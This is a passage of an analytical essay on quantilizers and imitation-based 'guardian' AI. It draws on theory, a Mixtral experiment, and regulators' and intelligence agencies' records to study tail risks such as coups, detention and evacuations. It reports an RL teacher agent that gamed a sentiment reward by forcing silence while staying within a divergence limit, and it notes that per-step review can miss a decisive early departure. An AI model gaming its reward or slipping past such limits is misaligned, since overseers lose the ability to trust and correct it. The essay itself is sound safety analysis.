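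More data reduces the problem, but extremely slowly. With more records, fewer simple events remain unprecedented, so the partners need longer descriptions and lose weight. But Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest unprecedented event still to come eventually grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity, even the logarithm of the logarithm of the amount of data. Their proof uses dates, because some future moments, such as round numbers, are always simple to describe and have never occurred before. They also point to self-driving cars, which still meet unprecedented road conditions all the time despite their developers' enormous datasets. A guardian would face the problem even without such a date, because its own appointment is unprecedented for everyone in the records.

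### How the argument applies to quantilizers

Cohen and colleagues mention quantilization as a closely related approach but don't prove anything about it. Step 5 still applies directly to quantilization, because a quantilizer draws its actions from the same imitator.

A quantilizer might choose one plan for its whole term of office, with the minimum share set at one in a million. The score-maximizing plans rank at or near the top. With q = 0.01, the quantilizer has at least a 1 in 10,000 chance of picking one of them, and with q at one in a million, it may always pick one. If those plans kill all eight billion people, the imitator's average hidden cost is at least 8,000 deaths, even if the real officials would never have harmed anyone. The bound at q = 0.01 is then at least 800,000 deaths. Taylor's theorem still holds, but designers who based k on the officials' behavior would have set it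 to zero.

The figure of 20 bits is only for illustration, and it makes the argument look stronger than it is. Part of the extra length is the same for every event and utility function. Cohen and colleagues call this part small, but it has to cover a search procedure and some probability theory, which would probably take hundreds of bits. At 300 bits the guaranteed share is about one in 10^90, far smaller than any q that anybody would use. The theorem therefore gives little reason for alarm about a single choice with a moderate q.

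The theorem is less reassuring over many separate choices, because the factors of 1/q multiply. At q = 0.01 each choice offsets about 6.6 bits, so 46 choices can offset 300. Each step would have to be only somewhat unusual, because no single choice could offset a probability of one in 10^90. The theorem also gives only a minimum share. The actual share could be far larger, because a model trained on novels about machines that take over the world already contains most of the description it would need.

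Low coverage would also lead designers to choose a small q. If coverage is one in a million, they may set q to one in a million, which offsets about 20 bits. They would then rely on every harmful maximizing plan being rarer in the model than the plans that work.

### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues looked for the effect in the base version of Mixtral-8x7B, a language model that was nearly state of the art when they used it. The base version was trained only to predict text. They used reinforcement learning to train an agent to play a teacher in a conversation, while Mixtral played the student. A small program rated the sentiment of each student reply from 0 to 1, and the rating was the agent's reward. Mixtral was also the base policy, standing in for the imitator. Each conversation ran for 256 tokens (words or pieces of words).

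A common way to limit divergence is to give the agent a fixed penalty per token. Cohen and colleagues couldn't make this work, because the reward outweighed the penalty once the agent found a high-reward strategy, and a penalty large enough to prevent that also prevented any learning. So they built a fixed limit on total divergence per conversation into the agent. The limit was 20 nats for three agents and 10 nats for four others, one of which they discarded because it had learned too little.

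The agents allowed 20 nats of divergence learned to say nothing. If the teacher is silent, the student soon falls silent too, and an empty reply counts as neutral, worth 0.5. Many empty replies fit into one conversation, and these agents fit in still more by changing from double to single line spacing. The agents allowed 10 nats couldn't force complete silence, but they used nearly all of their allowance to move towards it, with moderate success. Most of the divergence came in the first few turns. After that, Mixtral itself predicted silence, so staying silent added almost no divergence.

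Another language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, compared transcripts in pairs and rated the teacher worse when it had more room to optimize. It chose the untrained base model over the 10-nat agents in 84.7% of pairs and over the 20-nat agents in 88.7%. It chose the 10-nat agents over the 20-nat agents in 82.3% of pairs.

The 10-nat result is the more informative one. A limit of 10 nats corresponds roughly to behaviour that occurs once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues find it implausible that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing in reply to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you." If they're right, the agent stayed within 10 nats of the model while moving further than that from the people who wrote the model's training text. They didn't measure the real frequency, so this conclusion depends on their judgement.

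They then doubled the length of the conversations to 512 tokens and kept the total divergence allowed the same, which halved the amount allowed per token. Even so, empty replies were about as frequent as before with 10 nats and more frequent with 20. An agent that needs only a few unusual steps to enter a new pattern benefits from it for longer in a longer conversation. A reviewer who looks at the average departure per step would find a long-serving guardian very normal, even if it had made one decisive change early on.

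The experiment leaves part of the theory untested. Silence is a simple policy, but its high score isn't what makes it simple, so the result doesn't show that high-scoring policies tend to be simple. The experiment also used one base model and one reward, and both Mixtral and the model that judged the transcripts are now much weaker than the best models. Stronger models might imitate people better in familiar conversations, but the theorem gives no reason to expect the same improvement in unprecedented ones.

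A moderate quantilizer would have done better here than the 10-nat agents. Those agents failed to force complete silence, which suggests that fully silent conversations make up less than one in 22,000 of the base model's output. If so, a quantilizer that ranked whole conversations with q = 0.01 would produce a fully silent conversation at most about once in 220 tries. It would need a q of about one in 485 million to match the 20-nat limit.

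### Prompts and false certainty

Designers who have no records of a guardian might describe the role to a language model and ask it to continue. The description alone greatly weakens the guarantee. Carey argues that models which generate human-like text can be seen as quantilizers with a very low q, equal to the chance that a person would write the prompt. If one document in a billion opens with a guardian's logbook, the prompt can make a harmful continuation up to a billion times likelier than it is in human writing generally. Selecting the top hundredth of the continuations can add another factor of 100. The existing documents that open this way are probably fiction, whose writers have dramatic reasons to make guardians behave badly.

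Neural networks that imitate experts can have the opposite fault to the model in Cohen and colleagues' proof, becoming too certain in unfamiliar situations. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (Rudner, Lu and colleagues, 2022) describes a network trained on demonstrations of a simulated robot hand opening a door. Its predictions should have become less certain in situations far from the demonstrations, but their spread shrank almost to zero there and kept shrinking during training. The network had used its limited capacity to fit the demonstrated situations, and training did not reward uncertainty elsewhere.

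A guardian built on such a model would predict an official's response to an unprecedented warning with near certainty, but without any basis for it. The probability would be as concentrated as the 99.99% in the health minister example, but here the prediction would be a guess. The quantilizer would follow it almost regardless of how the actions were ranked, and designers who looked only at the narrow spread might mistake it for knowledge of human behaviour.

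Rudner and colleagues got much better results with Gaussian processes, a statistical method in which uncertainty grows with distance from the data. Their agents learned faster and performed better on simulated walking and hand-manipulation tasks. Wide uncertainty helped because it let the agents explore. In a guardian, however, it gives probability to actions that no official would take, and the quantilizer can select them. The narrow model and the wide one both fail because the demonstrations contain no information about the new situation.

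An agent's own actions can make prediction harder by leading to unfamiliar situations. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning methods for robots and other physical systems, describes how a small error, such as a misaligned grasp, can lead a robot into situations its demonstrations never covered, where further errors become likely. Similarly, a guardian that quarantines a city based on a model's guess must then predict what officials would do in a city quarantined by an AI.

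### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose an imitator that gives each action the lowest probability that any credible hypothesis assigns to it. When the hypotheses differ, these probabilities can add up to less than one, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks a human what to do.

For the laboratory warning, suppose two hypotheses about the officials are credible:

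| Response | First hypothesis | Second hypothesis | Cautious imitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone the director | 70% | 50% | 50% |
| Send inspectors | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| Order an air strike | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| Ask a human | – | – | 20% |

An ordinary Bayesian imitator that weighted both hypotheses equally would give the air strike a probability of 5%, but the cautious imitator gives it 0% because one credible hypothesis rules it out.

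A parameter sets how much weight a hypothesis needs to count as credible. If this threshold is low enough and the initial hypotheses include the true description of the demonstrators, that description is very likely to remain credible permanently. As long as it does, the imitator is never more likely than the demonstrators to take any given action, so any KL limit relative to the imitator is at least as strict as the same limit relative to the demonstrators.

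The benefit carries over to quantilizers. A quantilizer makes an action at most 1/q times as likely as under the cautious imitator, and so at most 1/q times as likely as among the real officials. Taylor's bound then holds with the officials' k, apart from any harm done by asking and waiting. If the officials would never order a strike in this situation, the quantilizer never orders one at any q. This fixes the failure in step 5, where a model gave some probability to a harmful action that the people would not take.

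The repair is still theoretical. The cautious imitator, like Solomonoff induction, cannot be computed, and Cohen and colleagues have no practical approximation to test. They mention training several models and comparing their predictions, but are reluctant to endorse this where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the models cover all the relevant hypotheses. The models might share a blind spot, especially if they learned from the same records. Cohen and colleagues also expect the approach to limit how far an agent can outperform people.

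The sum, over all time, of the cube of the probability of asking is finite, so the imitator can't keep asking often forever. But this limit on the total doesn't control when the questions come. A guardian's questions would cluster in its first months and in new kinds of emergency, when people have least time to answer. Waiting for a reply during an outbreak also amounts to temporarily refusing to act.

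Robots get similar help through what *Physical AI* calls interactive imitation, in which an expert supervises the robot in the situations the robot itself gets into. *Uncertainty-Based Smooth Policy Regularisation for Reinforcement Learning with Few Demonstrations* (2025) describes the main challenge of imitation learning as generalizing to unseen situations from limited demonstrations. Interactive imitation addresses this because the expert knows, for example, how to grasp a cup from an awkward angle, even if nobody has recorded a demonstration of it.

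No one has comparable expertise in acting as guardian. If the imitator asks a panel of public health officials whether to seal off a city of ten million people because of a disputed warning, the officials are improvising. Asking them removes the model's errors about what people would do, but not the officials' own errors about the job. The guarantee would limit the agent to actions the officials might take, but the average harm they would cause in that situation is still unknown.

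The officials may also answer differently from how they would act. An adviser on the telephone may be bolder because he doesn't have to carry out the order or face the families afterwards. Or the panel may fear blame for approving a quarantine and recommend another meeting. The theory also assumes that one of the hypotheses describes how the demonstrators decide. If the panel's membership changes and its members learn from each crisis, that hypothesis would have to cover those changes too.

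Even so, asking would produce a record that no archive has of people's decisions about the guardian's own situations. Designers could start before they gave any agent the power to act, by putting invented warnings to the panel and comparing the answers. The answers would show how much the officials disagree and which drastic measures they are willing to consider, but not whether those measures work, because an invented outbreak has no real outcome to check them against.

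## The record of regulators and inspectors

Regulators are an obvious place to look for a reference actor because their job is to prevent harm, they have legal power over other people's dangerous activities, and they record much of what they do. An inspector who decides whether a laboratory may stay open, for example, does a small part of the guardian's job.

Most of what regulators do is routine, such as issuing licences, inspecting premises, sending warnings and imposing fines. Occasionally they take much more forceful action, such as closing a plant overnight, grounding a fleet of aircraft or banning a company from a market. In the worst emergencies, governments order people to leave their homes. Measures like these tend to score well on any goal of the form "prevent this accident", so they would fill much of the upper tail. The responses that regulators never make also matter, because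 a quantilizer can't pick them.

### What inspectors missed in Iraq

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sends inspectors to check that countries aren't diverting nuclear material to weapons. Before 1991, its inspectors in Iraq mainly checked the material and sites that Iraq had declared. Meanwhile, Iraq worked secretly in undeclared buildings at Tuwaitha, its nuclear research centre. An article in the IAEA's bulletin argues that Iraq couldn't have developed most of its secret activities there if inspectors had had the wider access and information that a later agreement, the Additional Protocol, gave them.

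The agency has an interest in blaming its old rules. The article also says that the agency would have known more about Iraq's intentions if it had been able to analyse the many open sources of the late 1980s. Inspectors need no right of entry to read published material, so weak powers of access are probably not the whole explanation. People whose job is to check declarations may get used to looking only at what has been declared.

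The Iraq Inquiry, Britain's official inquiry into the 2003 war, quotes an assessment that Iraq could have made its first nuclear weapon by 1993 if the 1991 Gulf War hadn't interrupted the work, two years earlier than estimated before the Gulf War. Iraqi officials also told the IAEA about a crash programme to recover highly enriched uranium from reactor fuel and turn it into metal by April 1991. The agency thought inspectors could readily have detected this. But an inspector can only report missing fuel, and somebody else has to decide what to do. Coalition air raids stopped the programme in January 1991, when it was already behind schedule.

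Inspectors did much better after the war, when a UN Security Council resolution obliged Iraq to disclose its weapons programmes. Iraq still tried to mislead them. David Kay, one of the chief inspectors, writes in a Middle East Policy Council article that Iraq's first declaration, in April 1991, denied that it had any prohibited nuclear material. The Federation of American Scientists recounts that Iraq admitted to weapons research only in mid-October, during the seventh inspection, and generally acknowledged activities only after inspections had exposed them. The Iraq Inquiry reports that by the end of 1992 the removal of Iraq's fissionable material to Russia and the destruction of many large installations under IAEA supervision were mostly complete.

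Designers could choose between two records of the same profession. The post-war inspectors searched, whereas the earlier ones had mostly checked, and the post-war record offers much better coverage. But the post-war inspectors were dealing with a recently defeated government and had the Security Council's backing. If an agent copied their demands in a country that had not lost a war, it might be refused, and the records would contain few examples of what to do next.

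Inspectors have an easier time when a government wants them to believe it. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2023) published a participant's account of the inspections in Iraq, South Africa and Libya. South Africa built seven nuclear explosive devices, secretly dismantled them by 1991, and voluntarily declared the programme in 1993. A guardian would get little practice from cases like this, since the governments and laboratories that most need watching are unlikely to disclose their work voluntarily.

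National regulators are similarly limited to their own territory. From 2007 to 2016, the European Union barred Lion Air, an Indonesian airline with a poor safety record, from flying to its member states. This protected passengers in Europe, but the EU had no power over Lion Air's flights within Indonesia. In 2011, during the ban, the airline ordered 230 aircraft from Boeing. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Final Committee Report* on the Boeing 737 MAX calls this the largest single order in Boeing's history.

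### Boeing's part in certifying the 737 MAX

Before a new airliner can carry passengers in the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to certify its design. The FAA lets manufacturers' employees do much of the checking on its behalf. By 2016 it had delegated 87% of the certification work on the 737 MAX to Boeing, according to Fierce Sensors' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*. That work included plans that covered MCAS, software that could push the plane's nose down without a command from the pilots.

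The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX on 8 March 2017. On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after takeoff, killing all 189 people on board. The FAA let the plane keep flying. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after takeoff, killing all 157 on board and bringing the total deaths to 346. Regulators then grounded the plane for 20 months.

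The House committee's Democratic staff, who wrote its report, blamed flawed engineering assumptions, a lack of openness at Boeing and "regulatory capture" at the FAA, meaning that the regulator had come to serve the industry it was supposed to control. Other investigators reached compatible conclusions, so the criticism doesn't depend on one party's staff alone. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA hadn't completely understood the safety system tied to both crashes, Shepardson (2021) reported for Reuters. Staff of the Senate Commerce Committee, working under a Republican chairman, found that Boeing had inappropriately influenced the FAA's simulator tests of pilots' reaction times during recertification, after both crashes.

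A regulator can be captured without being bribed. Boeing knew far more about the 737 MAX than the FAA did. The employees who checked the design for the FAA were paid by Boeing, and each month of delay would have cost the company money. The future passengers who would have gained from a delay didn't know anyone was making the decision. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists production pressure and a culture of concealment among the committee's main findings, and both make it harder for a regulator to learn what it needs to know.

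Boeing and the FAA have both suggested that the 737 MAX's certification complied with FAA regulations. If that's right, designers couldn't clean up the base distribution by removing cases where officials broke the rules, because the 737 MAX would stay in the data as an example of normal, lawful work.

A quantilizer wouldn't necessarily repeat the FAA's mistake. The FAA waited after the first crash, but an agent with the goal of preventing crashes might well have ranked grounding the fleet near the top and chosen it. Ranking by score removes a good deal of leniency, since lenient actions tend to score badly. A captured regulator is most dangerous as a model for gathering evidence, because the agent needs accurate information to rank its options well. If it also picks its methods of investigation from the FAA's usual ones, it may let the manufacturer run the tests and then rank its options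 using the manufacturer's results.

### Deaths after the Fukushima evacuation

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami caused a severe accident at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power station. The Japanese government ordered everyone within 3 km to leave that night and everyone within 20 km to leave the next day. On 15 March it told people between 20 and 30 km away to stay indoors. It later ordered the evacuation of other areas where people might receive more than 20 millisieverts (mSv) of radiation within a year. The average person in Japan receives about 2.2 mSv a year from natural sources. The number of evacuees in Fukushima Prefecture peaked at 164,865, according to Tamura City's *福島県の復興状況について* (2026), and 22,625 people were still displaced in May 2026.

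Japan officially counts disaster-related deaths, meaning deaths from injuries that worsened or from illnesses caused by the strain of evacuee life. The latest count, the Reconstruction Agency's *東日本大震災における震災関連死の死者数* (2026), lists 2,350 such deaths for Fukushima Prefecture up to the end of 2025. Of those who died, 2,112 were aged 66 or over. The total includes people displaced by the earthquake and tsunami, so it doesn't measure deaths from the nuclear evacuation alone.

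The timing of the deaths hints at how much the nuclear evacuation contributed. In Fukushima, 939 of the deaths (40%) came more than a year after the disaster. In Miyagi and Iwate, the prefectures to the north that the tsunami also devastated, only 57 of 1,404 (4%) came that late. Long displacement from the area around the plant is the most likely reason for the difference, but local governments certify deaths without uniform national criteria, which could explain part of it. The true number may also be higher. According to Jiji Press' *15 Years On, Japan Still Struggles with Disaster-Related Deaths* (2026), authorities count a death only if the family applies for condolence money and the application succeeds.

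Despite these deaths, the evacuation did reduce people's exposure to radiation. UNSCEAR, the UN's scientific committee on radiation, estimates that it spared adults up to about 40 millisieverts and infants' thyroids up to about 500 milligrays, a measure of the radiation energy that tissue absorbs. The infant dose is large compared with that in the places nobody had to leave, where the highest average for infants was about 21 milligrays. The UN Information Service (2021) quotes UNSCEAR's chair as saying that no harm to residents' health had been documented that could be directly attributed to radiation. This doesn't show that the evacuation was pointless, because the people in the most contaminated areas had left.

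Murakami, Ono and colleagues (2015), in *Was the Risk from Nursing-Home Evacuation after the Fukushima Accident Higher*, made the clearest comparison of the two dangers. They studied three nursing homes 20 to 30 km from the plant, outside the compulsory evacuation zone. All three chose to evacuate within two weeks, partly from fear of radiation and partly because they lacked medical supplies. Over the next 90 days, their residents died at about eight times the rate before the disaster. In homes in the nearby city of Soma, where residents stayed put, the death rate was about two and a half times what it had been.

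Murakami and colleagues estimate that the 191 residents lost 11,000 days of life in total to the rapid evacuation, or about 58 days each. Judging by the homes in Soma, perhaps 880 of those days were lost to the shock of the disaster. If everyone had waited three months, until other homes were ready for them, residents and staff would have lost 27 days in total to the extra radiation. Even if everyone had received a dose of 100 mSv, they would have lost 5,800 days. The comparison leaves out any other harm to residents from a slower evacuation. They might have run short of medicine while they waited, for example. Most of the radiation risk would also have fallen on the staff, who were younger and had more years in which to develop cancer.

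Murakami and colleagues don't blame the homes, since nobody knew at the time whether the reactors would get worse. The case for keeping people away for years is more doubtful. Waddington, Thomas and colleagues, in *J-value assessment of relocation measures following the nuclear power plant accidents* (2017), weighed the cost of relocation against the life expectancy it saved and found no justification for relocating 160,000 people long term. Other scholars disputed this, and *Reply to Kasperski, Kuchinskaya and Josephson* (2018) continued the argument.

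This harm is worrying for a quantilizer because the action that causes it could rank near the top. Evacuation greatly reduces exposure to radiation, so a utility function that scored only exposure would rank the immediate evacuation of every nursing home near the top and leave out the 11,000 days.

### Which mistakes people notice

The 346 people who died in the two crashes can be identified by name, and the public knows what killed them. Paul Njoroge, who lost his wife, three children and mother-in-law in the second crash, testified before the House committee. The nursing home residents died one by one, often of illnesses that might have killed them anyway, and only a statistical comparison could show that moving them had done so much harm.

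Regulators are more likely to be blamed for harm from what they approve than for harm from delay. If an agency approves a harmful drug, the people it harms can find out and complain. If the agency takes two extra years to approve a good drug, some patients die in the meantime, but their families seldom learn that the drug would have saved them. An official who wants to avoid blame therefore has a reason to delay even when delay leads to more deaths.

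This makes the approval of the 737 MAX look puzzling. Part of the explanation is that Boeing would have noticed a delay immediately and known whom to complain to, which scattered patients usually can't do. So a dataset of regulators' decisions may contain too much delay where nobody powerful is waiting for an answer, and too much leniency where a large company is. An imitation model trained on both kinds of case would probably learn to be lenient with some applicants and slow with others, rather than learn good judgement.

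In an emergency, the same fear of blame can push officials towards drastic action. An official who leaves people near a damaged reactor is responsible if radiation harms them, while deaths from an evacuation look like bad luck. A recent failure can have the same effect. The Iraq Inquiry notes that the discoveries of 1991 led Britain's intelligence assessors to look at Iraq's potential capability on a "worst case" basis. Aviation regulators may likewise be stricter after 2019 than they were in 2017. Designers would have to choose which years to include, and the choice could considerably change the distribution's upper tail.

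### The good record of commercial aviation

These cases are failures that people chose to investigate, so they give a gloomy picture of regulators. The Department of Transportation OIG, which wrote the critical audit of the 737 MAX, also wrote that the FAA has "historically maintained an excellent safety record". The House committee called the second crash extraordinary partly because aviation safety had advanced so much over the previous two decades. Between February 2009 and January 2025, no crash of a US passenger airline killed more than one person.

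Regulators share the credit for this with airlines, manufacturers and accident investigators, and it's hard to say how much belongs to each. But when investigators find that a worn part or a gap in pilot training caused a crash, a regulator, unlike the others, can make every airline under its authority fix the problem, including those that would rather save the money.

A guardian could copy only some of this success. Aviation regulators learn from a very large number of flights and from many small, mostly nonfatal failures. A guardian against global catastrophes would have hardly any such failures to learn from, and the first might leave no chance to prevent another. Aviation's improvements also come largely from routine work, such as setting maintenance standards and checking that airlines meet them. A quantilizer that ranks responses to a single alarm would usually pass over this work,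 because a new maintenance standard doesn't help with the immediate emergency.

The more encouraging evidence comes from the upper tail. Grounding an aircraft or suspending a licence is drastic, but it mostly costs money, and regulators can reverse it when they learn more. Moving a frail 90-year-old out of a nursing home is different, because moving her back can't undo the effects.

### What a regulator's tail would do about the laboratory

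Suppose the 1,000 equally likely responses to the laboratory warning come from regulators. Most would be telephone calls, requests for documents and ordinary inspections. The top ten might include orders to close the laboratory, seize its samples and isolate its staff. An air strike would be very unlikely, since regulators don't command aircraft. This is a fairly good list for a licensed laboratory in a country that cooperates. Closing the building would probably work if the warning were true, and the owner could reopen it within weeks if the warning were false.

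The remaining danger comes from measures like those at Fukushima. Suppose two of the 1,000 responses empty the care homes near the laboratory, so that the pathogen finds fewer vulnerable people to infect, and that both rank in the top ten. Regulators would do this once in 500 warnings, but a quantilizer with q = 0.01 would do it once in five. If the homes have 10,000 residents and each loses 58 days of life, as in Minamisoma, the average loss rises from 1,160 days of life per warning to 116,000. The utility function doesn't include these lost days, and if the warning is false, the residents get no benefit from the move.

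The guardian's ability to act abroad adds another risk. An order to close a laboratory is a mild measure when local police enforce it and the owner can challenge it in court. If a guardian enforced the same order in another country by cutting off the laboratory's electricity or sending in robots, the host government might treat it as an attack. The regulators' record would not show this risk, because regulators almost never enforce their orders on foreign soil.

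The list would be much worse if the laboratory were secret. A regulator can't suspend the licence of a laboratory that never applied for one, and inspectors who rely on declarations may never learn that the building exists. If a warning arrives and the host government denies everything, as Iraq did for months, even the top ten responses might be letters, requests for access and referrals to somebody with more power.

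## The record of intelligence agencies

Intelligence work is the existing job closest to the guardian's. Intelligence agencies look for threats that other people want to hide, such as a laboratory that a government denies having. They work in countries where they have no legal authority, and governments expect them to act before anyone gets hurt. Their record therefore looks like a promising source of actions that would work.

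Intelligence agencies mostly gather and assess information. Analysts read intercepted messages, compare satellite photographs and write assessments, while officers abroad recruit informants. Agencies only occasionally turn to covert action, meaning secret operations that try to change events in another country, such as sabotaging a factory, arming a rebel group or helping to arrange a coup. A utility function that scores prevention would rank covert action near the top, because a successful coup may remove a threat that an assessment only describes.

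### Coups and assassination plots

In *Covert Regime Change*, the political scientist Lindsey O'Rourke assembled a dataset of American attempts to overthrow foreign governments during the Cold War. Her website for the book gives assassinating a leader, sponsoring a coup and secretly aiding dissidents as examples. She found 64 covert attempts between 1947 and 1989, and only six overt ones. War on the Rocks (2019) reports that the covert attempts failed more than 60% of the time. Most also became public, and many backfired in unexpected ways.

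A success rate of nearly 40% is high for such a difficult task, but it measures only whether a new government took power, not whether the threat went away or what the new government did next. O'Rourke's category of "preventive" operations is uncomfortably close to the guardian's job. These operations aim to stop a state from taking steps, such as joining a rival alliance, that might make it dangerous later. A guardian could apply the same reasoning to a government that funds risky research on pathogens.

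Sixty-four attempts in 43 years is about three every two years. Suppose a quantilizer with q = 0.01 faced the same decisions as the American government. If overthrowing a government always ranked near the top, the quantilizer could attempt it up to 100 times as often, or about 150 times a year, in a world where the United Nations has 193 members.

Assassination was rarer and less successful. In 1975, a Senate committee under Frank Church published its findings in *Alleged Assassination Plots Involving Foreign Leaders*, which Nicholas Horrock summarized for the New York Times in *Senate Panel, Reporting on C.I.A., Asserts U.S. Aides Were Involved in Plots*. The committee found that American officials had started plots to kill Fidel Castro of Cuba and Patrice Lumumba of the Congo, and had become involved in plots that led to the deaths of Ngo Dinh Diem of South Vietnam, Rafael Trujillo of the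 Dominican Republic and General René Schneider of Chile. Lumumba was also assassinated, but the committee found no evidence that a plot begun by American officials had killed any foreign leader.

Castro survived at least eight attempts between 1960 and 1965, according to the College of Wooster's introduction to the documents. The methods ranged from poisoned cigars to hired mafia killers, and some of the CIA officers involved in the early attempts said they weren't used to anything so brazen. The Church Committee's chronology begins in December 1959, when Allen Dulles, the CIA's director, approved giving "thorough consideration" to "the elimination of Fidel Castro." That approval didn't commit anyone to a killing, but a quantilizer that made each later decision separately could get from it to a murder far more often than the CIA did, because the factors of 1/q multiply.

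### Secret prisons

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the CIA held terrorism suspects in secret prisons abroad and interrogated some of them brutally. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Study on the CIA's Detention and Interrogation Program* (2014) grew out of an earlier investigation into the agency's destruction of interrogation videotapes.

CIA leaders told officials that the programme held 98 people, but the agency's records showed at least 119, according to PBS's *The CIA Torture Report*, a guide to the findings. The CIA used what it called enhanced interrogation techniques on 39 of them. It had no proper grounds for holding at least 26 of the 119, including an intellectually disabled man whom it detained only to pressure a family member.

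With an error rate that high, Taylor's bound gives no protection against wrongful detention. At q = 0.01 it allows the rate to rise by a factor of 100, and 100 times 22% is more than 100%. Whether the rate would rise depends on the ranking. A quantilizer's ranking might well favor detaining relatives as leverage, because that makes suspects talk, even though it wouldn't favor detaining innocent people as such.

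The ranking would also be suspect. The Irish Times' *US Senate Intelligence Committee torture report* recounts the committee's conclusions that the harsh techniques weren't an effective way to get intelligence and that several detainees had invented information under torture. Yet Calabresi (2014) reported in Time that the agency had misrepresented the programme to the White House. The agency's record would include brutal interrogation among the possible actions, and a utility function built from the agency's own evaluations would probably rank it too high.

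In its comments on the study, the CIA (2014) blamed management failures at several levels during a period when the response to the attacks had stretched its managers to the limit. That is a reasonable excuse for people, but it is less comforting in a reference actor, because a guardian would do much of its most important work in similar conditions, just after something terrible has happened.

### A vaccination campaign as cover

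Some of the clearest evidence of damage by intelligence agencies comes from an operation that only tried to collect information, though covert action has also caused harm.

In the summer of 2010, the CIA learned that Osama bin Laden might be living in a walled compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. It watched the compound by satellite and from a nearby house, but it wanted proof before American forces entered the territory of an important partner. *In Vaccines We Trust?* (Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann, 2021) describes how the CIA recruited a Pakistani doctor, Shakil Afridi, to run a hepatitis B vaccination campaign. The CIA planned to get DNA from children in the compound and compare it with DNA from bin Laden's sister, who had died in Boston. Afridi hired junior health workers who didn't know the purpose. They started in a poor part of the city in March 2011 and moved a few weeks later to the suburb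 where the compound stood. A nurse reportedly got inside, but it is still unclear whether the team obtained any DNA.

American forces killed bin Laden that May. In July the Guardian revealed the ruse, and the Pakistani Taliban used it to support their claims that health workers were spies and that polio vaccination was a plot to sterilize Muslims.

To measure the effect, Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann used survey records of 18,795 children under about two years old in 115 districts. They compared children born before the revelation with children born after it, and districts where Islamist parties were popular with districts where they weren't. They assumed that parents in districts where these parties were popular were more likely to hear the Taliban's claims and believe them. To avoid relying on parents' memories, they counted a vaccination only if the interviewer could see it on the child's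 card.

Vaccination rates fell by between 23% and 39% in districts with strong Islamist support (the 90th percentile) relative to those with little (the 10th). Vaccination drives hadn't become less common in the districts with strong support, so more parents probably refused. Polio also rose, and a one-standard-deviation increase in Islamist support was associated with about 0.8 extra cases per district, roughly equal to the average number of cases.

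The method can't separate the effect of the ruse from that of the Taliban's propaganda, which existed before 2011. But the ruse gave the Taliban a true story to spread, and Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann think it made the Taliban's false claims more believable. Their comparison would also miss any fall in vaccination that was the same everywhere, so the total damage could be larger than they estimate. The White House later announced that the CIA had promised not to use vaccination programmes as cover again.

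The ruse is a hard case for a quantilizer because it looks mild. It injured nobody directly, the children received real vaccines, and it might have produced proof of bin Laden's location without an invasion. A utility function that scored only the value of the information could easily rank it in the top hundredth. The harm came when the ruse became public. O'Rourke found that most covert regime-change operations became public, which suggests that designers should treat exposure as the normal outcome when they estimate k.

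They also couldn't prevent this kind of harm by deleting covert action from the data and keeping intelligence collection, because the vaccination campaign was done to collect intelligence.

### Bombing a reactor

In June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad, because Israel feared that Iraq would use it to make plutonium for a bomb. According to USC Dornsife, Israel had tried sabotage two years earlier, damaging the reactor's core while it awaited shipment in the French town of La Seyne-sur-Mer. An air force carried out the raid, so it isn't strictly an intelligence agency's own action, but warnings from such agencies can lead to raids like this.

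The raid destroyed the Osirak reactor, but its effect on Iraq's search for a bomb is much less clear. Braut-Hegghammer (2011) uses new Iraqi sources in *Revisiting Osirak* to argue that the raid set off a secret weapons programme that hadn't existed before, while forcing Iraq onto a harder and slower technical route. Ten years later Iraq was close to being able to build a weapon. Her policy brief for the Belfer Center, *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, adds that Iraq had intended to use Osirak to gain know-how rather than to produce plutonium for weapons. According to the Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux*, Saddam Hussein responded to the raid by increasing the number of scientists and the funding at Tuwaitha tenfold. On this account, the secret work that IAEA inspectors missed in the 1980s was partly a result of the raid.

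The best argument for the raid comes from Iraqi records that American forces captured after 2003. In March 1979, Saddam told senior officials that he wanted a nuclear weapon so that Iraq could fight a long conventional war against Israel without fear of nuclear retaliation. Brands and Palkki (2011), in *Saddam, Israel, and the Bomb*, conclude that he wanted the bomb mainly for offensive reasons. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Why Did Saddam Want the Bomb?* (2011) gives a similar account and concludes that the raid set the Iraqi programme back several years. If a leader with those plans had kept his reactor, scientists and foreign suppliers, he might have started a weapons programme anyway, and by an easier route.

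These accounts are partly compatible. The captured records are strong evidence of what Saddam wanted, but they don't show how quickly he would have got it. Braut-Hegghammer's evidence bears more directly on the programme, though she can't observe what Iraq would have done without the Israeli raid. The raid probably made Iraq more determined and its work technically harder, but it's uncertain which effect was larger. Iraq never got the bomb, in large part because of the 1991 war and the inspections that followed, which nobody could have counted on in 1981.

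Other cases are also inconclusive. In *Attacking the Atom*, Kreps and Fuhrmann (2011) examined 16 attacks on nuclear facilities between 1942 and 2007. Peacetime attacks caused modest delays. Wartime attacks were less effective, often because the attackers missed or didn't know where the important targets were. The successful attacks came well before a threat was imminent, when attacks are also hardest to justify under international law. A quantilizer that scored attacks by the delay they cause would therefore tend to choose early strikes, when the evidence of a threat is weakest.

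States have often considered attacking nuclear programmes but have seldom done so. Braut-Hegghammer counts arguably only three attacks aimed narrowly at a nuclear programme. A quantilizer would undo much of this restraint, because a destroyed building is an obvious success by most measures, and it is easy to choose a measure that omits the enemy's increased determination.

### What secrecy hides

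Adequacy requires designers to know how much hidden harm an agency's actions cause on average. For regulators, they could at least count accidents, but for intelligence agencies they would have to rely on the operations that became public, which are not a random sample.

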